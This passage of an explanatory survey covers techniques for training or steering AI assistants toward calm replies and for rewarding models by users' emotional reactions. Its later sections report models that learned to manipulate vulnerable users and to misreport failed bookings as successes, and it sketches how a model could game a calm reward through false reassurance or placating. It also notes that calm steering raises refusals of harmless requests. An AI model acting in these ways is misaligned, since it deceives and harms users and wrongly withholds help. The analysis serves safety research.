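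Kim and Khalid judge the result by its gain, the slope of achieved against requested affect. They vary one request from −1 to 1 while keeping the other at zero, fit a line to the scores for each prompt and average the slopes:

gain = average over prompts of Σ(t − t̄)(s − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is the requested level, s is the measured level, and t̄ and s̄ are their averages. A model that did exactly as asked would have a gain of 1. If requests of −1, 0 and 1 produced scores of −0.10, 0.02 and 0.16, the gain would be 0.13.

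The trained Llama model's gain, the change achieved per unit requested, was 0.13 for arousal and 0.26 for valence. Moving the arousal request across its whole range, from −1 to 1, therefore shifted measured arousal by only about 0.26. Requested and achieved valence still had a correlation of 0.94, so reporting only correlations would have made the control look excellent.

Kim and Khalid's explanation is that DPO can only prefer replies that the model has produced. On average, the most extreme reply sampled for a prompt was only about 0.13 from neutral on arousal and 0.22 on valence. They also spread the targets evenly over the whole range and sampled more replies with more randomness. Gain for valence rose to 0.40, but gain for arousal averaged 0.14 and varied widely between training runs. Another model, Qwen3-8B, reached a gain of 0.25 for arousal. Kim and Khalid changed the targets and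 the sampling together, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

It is unclear what this means for making replies calmer. The figure of 0.13 doesn't indicate direction, so we can't tell whether very calm or very excited replies were missing. Kim and Khalid mainly discuss the difficulty of raising arousal. *Don't Get Too Excited* also suggests that this is difficult, since most of the models tested wrote with less arousal than they were prompted to. If models have trouble writing with high arousal, calm replies should be easier to get from them than excited ones.

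A developer may not need extreme calm. To use DPO to stop an assistant from answering an angry user frantically, the developer needs ordinary quiet replies to prefer and frantic ones to reject. Quiet replies are easy to sample, but frantic ones may be rare, so the developer could make them by asking a model to rewrite good answers in an alarmed tone. The prompts should also resemble messages from a user in the middle of an argument. Kim and Khalid's examples, which include headlines about outdated baby food and autism research, are a poor substitute.

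### Training a calm character

Character training starts from a written description of how the assistant should behave. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025) and used it to give 11 characters to three small models.

The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person principles for each character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the principles included in its instructions, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both.

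Two of the characters are meant to be calm. The principles for the "loving" one include a tone that is "calm, patient, and supportive". The "nonchalant" one is relaxed and, according to its principles, often downplays how urgent or serious things are.

The nonchalant character shows how a description of calm can produce livelier writing. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it was normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog. Before training, it listed six points, including checking the local noise rules and contacting animal control, and used no exclamation marks. After training, it suggested talking to the dog through the fence or enjoying "the free alarm system", and ended with "Just roll with it!" This reply had three exclamation marks and much less advice. It sounded untroubled, but it made the user's problem seem smaller.

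A user whose grandfather was dying received two short, gentle paragraphs from the loving character, and questions about their memories of him. The original model had offered seven suggestions, including palliative care. Some people would prefer the gentler reply, but it dropped practical information along with the brisk tone.

A better set of principles would separate tone from seriousness. For example, "I describe a problem as exactly as serious as it is" would allow a quiet reply to the tenant without making five weeks of cold sound minor. The developer would also need principles about honesty, because a harmful model can sound calm. Maiya and colleagues also trained a deliberately harmful character, whose principles included influencing people in a way that "appears calm, rational, and conversationally coherent".

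To measure how the method changed the models' manner, the researchers repeatedly let each model choose which of two traits to show in a reply, then had another model judge which one it showed. Before training, Gemma 3 4B, one of the small models, tended to be excitable, enthusiastic and anxious. After training on the loving principles, the three models ranked about 150 traits much more similarly, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. This suggests that training can give an excitable model much the same gentle character as the others, although nobody scored the replies for arousal.

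Maiya and colleagues report little loss of general ability, but the loving version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored about seven percentage points lower than the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The equivalent Llama model's score barely changed, and the Gemma model's improved. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, training for warmth made models less accurate on the same test, so developers who train a model to be gentle should check whether it has become less accurate.

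### Steering with a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector, like the one Kirk and colleagues used, for a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general method, which would work like this for calm:

1. Write pairs of opposite instructions, such as "Answer steadily, without alarm" and "Answer with alarm and urgency".
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both, and discard replies that don't show the intended manner.
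3. Average the model's internal activity over the calm replies and subtract its average over the agitated ones. The difference is the vector v.
4. As the model writes, add a multiple of the vector to its activity h, so that h becomes h + αv.

A larger α strengthens the effect, and a negative α reverses it. A developer can also use the vector to monitor whether the model is becoming agitated, without changing the model's activity.

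*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) used the same basic steps for six traits, including empathy, with five pairs of instructions for each. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those on the correct side of 50. The first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy worked poorly, partly because the judge misclassified replies. A stronger judge helped fix this. Arousal may need similar care, since language models judge it less well than valence.

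The subtraction in step 3 captures everything that differs between the two sets. If the calm replies are also kinder, adding the vector will make the model kinder too. That may be why Anthropic's vector for "calm", a pleasant state, made Claude more sycophantic.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, tried to isolate arousal. They built vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts, then found one direction that matched the emotions' valence and another, at right angles to it, that matched their arousal. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the arousal direction hardly changed the valence of its writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the strongest upward steering raised arousal by 0.50, but the strongest downward steering lowered it by only 0.16.

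The unsteered replies averaged 3.29, so their scores had room to fall. But the prompts were emotionally neutral, so the replies may have contained little agitation to remove. The regressor that scored them was also trained on mostly neutral sentences, from EmoBank. The experiment doesn't show how much steering would calm a heated reply.

Lowering arousal had larger effects on other behaviour. At a moderate strength, it reduced the share of answers that matched the user's stated political opinion from 78% to 61% in one test. At full strength, it raised refusals from 8% to 86% on a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. But arousal steering at full strength also made 29% to 71% of the output abnormal, so the refusal figure is weak evidence about normal use. At less than half that strength, under 2% of the output was abnormal.

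Steering a model towards calm makes it more likely to refuse, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the words themselves are the reason. Typical refusal words such as "can't" and "sorry" lie further towards low arousal than "sure" and "here". When the researchers froze the probabilities of 21 such words, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26% without any steering. An assistant could therefore turn down a reasonable request because its developer wanted a quieter tone.

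The fall in agreement seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, but Sun and colleagues lowered arousal without making the model more positive. They also used multiple-choice questions, while Anthropic used open-ended replies, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Steering can also damage writing when the direction is wrong or the steering is too strong. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), text steered towards joy scored 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 2.43 for text steered towards anger. Moderate steering doesn't guarantee the tone of every reply either. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) adjusted a model's warmth and distance through one internal coordinate, and some replies stayed enthusiastic at a fixed steering strength.

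### Cost, precision and coldness

| Method | Cost | Precision | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | Arousal scores or rewritten pairs, then more training | Removes an average preference but doesn't set a level | Less urgency or delight where they fit |
| Valence-arousal target | Modest: Kim and Khalid used one graphics processor | Right direction, but about an eighth of the requested change in arousal | Mistakes copied from the regressor |
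| Character training | Written principles and two rounds of fine-tuning | Broad change in manner | Traits that come with the description, such as playing down problems |
| Persona vector | No retraining, but access to the model's internals and tuning for each model | Adjustable strength, uneven effect | Refusals, lost warmth, garbled text at high strength |

Steering is the easiest method to try, but the right strength differs between models. Maiya and colleagues had to set it by hand at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma to get similar effects. They also had a judge model compare replies, and it rated character-trained ones more coherent than steered ones 78% to 94% of the time. A reward correction is the most natural choice for a company that already uses RLHF, but it is the least tested method for arousal.

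Any of the four could make an assistant colder if its measure of calm also picks up distance. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found a similar entanglement between sycophancy and warmth in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. When they steered a model away from sycophancy, its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth at the same time raised warmth only to 30. When they first gave each trait its own coordinate, so that changing one would interfere less with the other, warmth recovered to 42 or 43.

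They did not steer arousal, but a developer could use the same technique to lower arousal while holding warmth steady. The partial recovery suggests that some warmth might still be lost. The developer could check for this during training with the warmth measure from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" and "The stranger said".

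### Staying calm over a long conversation

A calm first reply is of limited use if the model becomes agitated later, and instructions alone don't seem to control a model's tone for long. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, pairs of chatbots talked for 20 rounds. In some pairs, one was told to be excited and the other calm. The gap between their arousal levels began at 1.2 to 2.2 points on a five-step scale and ended at 0.3 or less for all four models tested. The calm chatbot may have become livelier or the excited one may have settled down, but at least one stopped following its instructions.

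Character training may hold up better. Maiya and colleagues started conversations with a reply from the original model, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". They used a classifier to predict the intended character from that second reply. It scored 0.95 out of 1 for the fully trained Llama and 0.79 for a version trained without the reflections and self-conversations. The test covered only one further turn, with a user who wasn't upset.

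In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in three open models that runs from the usual assistant character to very different ones. In one model, "calm" was among the traits closest to the default assistant, and in another, "dramatic" was among those furthest from the assistant end. Over longer exchanges, the models stayed near that end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in philosophical conversations about AI and in therapy-like ones, where some of the users who most need a steady assistant are likely to be.

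The model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its position in the previous reply. A single distressed message can therefore shift that position, and a return to practical questions may shift it back.

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with activation capping, which steers only when necessary:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity h lies along the assistant direction v, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 2, the formula leaves a value of 3 unchanged but raises a value of 0.5 to 2. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that push the model into a harmful role, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

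They did not measure arousal, but a developer could cap a calm vector in the same way. The cap would leave most replies unchanged, so it should reduce warmth less than steering every word would. But it would limit delight as well as panic, so the developer would have to set it low enough for the assistant to celebrate with the jobseeker.

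## Can a model be trained on how its replies affect the user's state?

A model can learn to write calmly without making users any calmer. A developer could instead estimate the user's state before and after each reply and reward the model for replies that improve it. If the furious tenant settled after a blunt reply and grew angrier after a gentle one, the blunt reply would receive the higher reward.

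*MICA* (2026), which describes a training method for emotional-support chatbots, explains that the reward should depend on the change in the user's state, not its level. Suppose one reply lowers a user's mood from 80 to 75 out of 100, and another raises a different user's mood from 20 to 35. Rewarding the level would favour the first reply, even though it made a contented person feel worse.

It is hard to train a model on real users' reactions. Training compares several replies to the same message, and a person can't forget one reply before reacting to the next. Users would also have to rate their feelings at every turn, and some of the trial replies would upset people who were already distressed. Researchers have therefore mostly had a language model play the user. The alternative is to collect feedback once people know how things turned out.

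### RLVER: a single score for mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate users, each with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 updated the user's emotion score from 0 to 100, and the score at the end of the conversation was the training reward. The score represents how good the simulated user feels, so it is closer to valence than to arousal.

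Training raised Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user. Its replies contained more praise and empathy after training, but still rarely gave advice. Versions that did not reason before replying tended to settle into stock lines such as "I'm here for you". Such a line might make the user with the resignation email feel better without helping them decide whether to send it.

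### NeMo: soothing or guidance, depending on arousal

Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* that a single score misses changes in what people need. An upset person may need soothing before they can use guidance. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues against judging every turn by the same criteria.

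Bo and colleagues built a simulator, MindFlow, and a training method, NeMo, that learns from it. MindFlow tracks the simulated user's emotion, as numbers for valence and arousal, and their thinking, as written notes on how they explain the problem and what they plan to do. It then turns arousal into two weights, on the assumption that people take in guidance best at moderate arousal:

guidance weight = Beta(x; α, β) / highest value of Beta(x; α, β)

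soothing weight = 1 − guidance weight

Here x is arousal on a scale from 0 to 1, and Beta is a standard probability curve. With suitable values of α and β, the curve forms an inverted U. Dividing by the curve's highest value sets the guidance weight to 1 at its peak.

For example, the height of the Beta(3,3) curve is proportional to x²(1 − x)², where x is arousal. This product peaks at 0.0625 when arousal is 0.5, so guidance gets all the weight there. At an arousal of 0.8, the product is 0.0256, so guidance gets a weight of 0.0256 / 0.0625, or 0.41.

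| Arousal | Guidance | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Each simulated user has their own curve, with α = 1 + ad and β = 1 + (1 − a)d. The value a is the arousal at which that user is most receptive to guidance, and a larger d makes the curve narrower. Beta(3,3) has a = 0.5 and d = 4.

When the assistant replies, MindFlow first checks whether the reply offers the kind of support that the weights favour. A slower step updates the user's thinking and emotion, and a language model grades, from −10 to 10, how much each has improved since the previous turn. The emotion grade depends on valence and on whether arousal moved towards the user's own best level, so NeMo doesn't simply reward calm. MindFlow then writes the user's next message.

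In one published conversation, the simulated user is worn out by trying to help someone who won't leave the house. Soothing starts with a weight of 0.80, and the assistant mostly sympathises. By the sixth turn, guidance has a weight of 0.76, and the user and assistant are discussing how to raise the subject and when to stop pushing.

### From a simulated reaction to a training signal

NeMo uses these reactions in four steps:

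1. Restore the simulator to a point in a conversation and sample four possible replies.
2. Continue the conversation after each reply, and subtract the emotion and thinking scores at the starting point from the scores two turns later.
3. Combine the two gains into one reward.
4. Make the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

The second step, a forward rollout, measures effects that take a turn or two to appear. Looking two turns ahead worked better than looking one or three ahead, probably because one turn is too short to show delayed effects and three turns mix in the effects of later replies.

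For the third step, NeMo uses the curve's weights only if the two gains point the same way:

R = soothing weight × emotion gain + guidance weight × thinking gain

If one score rises and the other falls, each has a weight of 0.5. For a user at 0.8 on the Beta(3,3) curve, a reply that raises emotion by 10 and thinking by 4 scores 0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × 4 = 7.5. A reply that raises emotion by 10 but lowers thinking by 6, perhaps because it comforts the user with something false, scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.

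Bo and colleagues intended this rule to stop a gain on one score from making up for harm on the other. It only partly succeeds, since the comforting falsehood still earns a positive reward. For a user whose weights on the curve are 0.3 for soothing and 0.7 for guidance, the rule is counterproductive, because its equal weights raise the reward for that reply from −1.2 to 2.

The fourth step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which turns each reward into an advantage:

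Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once.

### NeMo's results

The table shows scores with MindFlow's simulated users. The last column uses people whose arousal curves follow a different pattern from those in training.

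| Model | Emotion | Thinking | Average | Average, unfamiliar curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 61.1 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 51.6 |
| RLVER | 74.0 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 69.9 |
| NeMo, after warm-up only | 82.6 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| NeMo | 88.9 | 69.3 | 79.1 | 73.4 |

Most of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. In the warm-up, DeepSeek-v3.2, a larger model with access to the simulated users' hidden needs, rewrote Qwen's replies. Qwen then learned to imitate the rewritten replies that matched those needs. The warm-up accounts for 14.6 of the 20.2 points that NeMo gained over the untrained model. With unfamiliar curves, reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points to the warm-up, and NeMo's lead over RLVER shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5.

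Four college students also compared whole conversations by NeMo and RLVER without knowing which was which. They preferred NeMo on most of the four criteria, including attentiveness and overall quality. But the users in those conversations were simulated, so the students were judging as onlookers.

In a test on real dialogues, NeMo wrote replies for PsyDial, a collection of mental-health support conversations. Its replies scored 3.11 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.96 for RLVER's and 2.34 for the untrained model's. NeMo's lead over RLVER was larger for guidance, at 3.00 to 2.65. These scores suggest that the training carries over to real problems, but they again measure the quality of the replies, not the state of anyone who read them.

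### One simulator for training and testing

MindFlow supplied both NeMo's reward and its main score, so a model that learned MindFlow's quirks would look as if it had learned to help people. In a related test, *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models talk to simulated users and found that each simulator favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max came third when it played the users and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second in its own simulation and tenth in Qwen3-Max's. Without those self-ratings, the two simulators ranked the models almost identically, and both rankings broadly matched people's rankings.

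Bo and colleagues also ran MindFlow with a different language model, and the earlier methods ranked in much the same order. NeMo also had the highest scores for thinking in two simulators from other researchers. These checks make it less likely that NeMo exploited one model's biases, but the first still used MindFlow's arousal curve and the second has no reported emotion scores.

The curve is the weakest part of the design. Bo and colleagues chose its range of shapes and did not fit them to data from people. The best evidence for an inverted U comes from laboratory tests of perception, not from studies of people taking advice. MindFlow's simulated users react better to replies that match the weights, so testing with them can't show whether real people want guidance at moderate arousal. The students rated a sample of 100 simulated turns and mostly found them reasonable, but a score of 3 out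 of 5 was enough to count as reasonable.

Even inside MindFlow, the curve did not help by itself. When Bo and colleagues used the curve's weights at every turn, without the exception for conflicting gains, the average was 72.8, lower than the 74.5 they got by ignoring the curve and always weighting the two gains equally. Combining the curve with the exception gave 79.1.

The curve also treats low arousal like high arousal. At an arousal of 0.1, Beta(3,3) gives soothing 87% of the weight, so someone who has been in bed all day gets much the same kind of reply as someone in a panic. The emotion grade rewards raising the arousal of the person in bed towards their best level, but a mainly sympathetic reply may be a poor way to do that. Suggesting a small practical step ("Open the curtains") would count as guidance, which gets little weight here.

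Using the method on real users would again require reading arousal from text, which even Claude Opus 4.8 did badly in PAIR. For a fairer test of the curve, researchers could ask people to rate their own arousal during a real problem, randomly give them soothing or guidance first, and see which left them better able to cope.

### Feedback after the consequences

Training could reward the wrong reply even with a perfect reading of the user's state two turns later. The user with the resignation email might feel calm at 11 p.m. because the assistant said resigning would go smoothly, then feel terrible on Monday. *Position* (2026) argues that preferences collected in a single session overvalue this kind of immediate mood repair. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes gathering feedback over a longer period as a remedy.

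Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why early feedback can corrupt training. Someone who rates advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that prediction. In simplified form:

immediate rating = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight rating = Σ P(s) × U(s)

U(s) is how good outcome s is for the user, b(s) is how likely the user thinks it is, and P(s) is how likely it is according to a simulation that leaves out what the chatbot said. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television. A suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If a false claim makes the shopper 90% sure that a set is 8K, the immediate rating is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the true chance is 10%, the hindsight rating is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by lying, but not the hindsight rating.

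In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback, with a language model as the evaluator. They then tested both on 200 people.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
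| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they learned whether the product met their needs, so measuring how users felt at the end of a chat would not have revealed the difference.

The experiment involved shopping and did not measure emotion. To apply the idea to calming, a developer could simulate the morning after the resignation email and ask whether the user was glad of the advice. This would be much less reliable than simulating a purchase, because the simulator would have to invent the manager's reaction, whereas whether a television is 8K is a matter of fact. The developer could instead ask real users the next day, but many won't answer, and by then a night's sleep or an argument at breakfast may have changed their mood more than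 the assistant did.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Better simulation can't settle these questions. The period matters because a tenant who is calmer tonight may be worse off in March if the boiler is still broken.

### Models that learned to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on users' reactions can go badly wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, these users described a temptation such as drug use and gave positive feedback if the chatbot supported it. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

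The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some of those details implied that the person was gullible, which made the task easier, but the result held without such hints.

Standard remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little in this setting, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but the behaviour sometimes became subtler. One chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. After filtering, it instead talked users out of booking. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

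Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed those users' feedback to be exploitable, so the study shows what training can produce but not how often this happens. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested training on real reactions at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji from Meta AI users, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

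In a live test, the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Training for hearts made the model's tone more "positive and bubbly", with more exclamation marks, which suggests that expressed arousal rose. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye, the training led the model to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations filled with repeated farewells.

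One pair of replies shows how such a reward could affect an unhappy user. The ordinary model's reply included the question "What's on your mind?" The reply that scored higher for hearts left out that question and instead offered reassurance that tough times are temporary, along with a list of resources. Han and colleagues did not report manipulation of vulnerable people, but this reply comforts the user without asking what is wrong.

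### How a model could game a reward for calm

A model rewarded for lowering arousal could learn similar shortcuts. Suppose a user has found a lump and is frightened. "It's almost certainly nothing" might calm them more than "Most lumps are harmless, but get it checked this week." A reward based on arousal alone would favour any false reassurance that people believe.

| Shortcut | Why arousal falls | What would reveal it |
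|---|---|---|
| Sedating: long, flat replies that put every decision off | The user loses energy | Separate ratings of tension and energy, and a record of whether the user did what they needed to |
| Placating: taking the user's side or giving in to a demand | The user has nothing left to argue about | Tests of sycophancy, and conversations in which the assistant ought to refuse |
| Avoiding hard truths: leaving out the doctor, the deadline or the risk | The reply contains nothing alarming | Questions about what the user now believes, and a rating once the outcome is known |
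| Ending difficult conversations early | The angriest users drop out of the average | Follow-up with everyone who started |

NeMo has some protection against sedating users, because its emotion grade should fall if a user's arousal drops below their best level. Its second score should catch some false comfort. But its lowest-rated reply in a safety test shows that empty soothing can still occur despite both scores. The user was afraid to go to work because people constantly scrutinized their clothes. NeMo called this difficult, suggested "a few deep breaths" and promised to be there, but it did not ask who was scrutinizing them or suggest a way to deal with it.

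EIBench partly tests for placating. In its "Defense" scenes, the assistant must calm a user who is pushing against a limit, without giving way. All 15 models left the simulated user in a worse state than they started in, though nearly all of the models did well at comforting people. Further training raised one small model's score on these scenes from −21.4 to +0.2. Because the score depends on the user's final anger and trust, a model could improve by giving way more often, so a developer should also record whether the assistant kept the limit.

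Adding accuracy to the reward helps only if the bonus is large enough. If an accurate reply gets one extra point, the honest answer about the lump scores 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, and the false one still scores higher, at 2.3. Han and colleagues suggest making helpfulness a condition instead of adding it to the total. In the lump example, a similar rule would give a reply no points for calming the user unless it was accurate and included the advice to see a doctor.

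Such a condition is only as reliable as the model that checks it. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that training for empathy led to severe exploitation of a reward model that gave replies a continuous score, and that pass-or-fail grades and comparisons with reference answers reduced the problem. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot suggests that a model may also find unwanted behaviour that the checker accepts. A developer should therefore keep some measures, such as next-day regret, out of training and use them only to test the finished model.

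Averages can hide the worst cases. If a comforting lie lowers arousal by 3 points in 2% of users and has no effect on the rest, the average falls by only 0.06 points. Developers would need to look separately at the users most likely to believe such a lie, including people who are isolated, manic or already dependent on the assistant.
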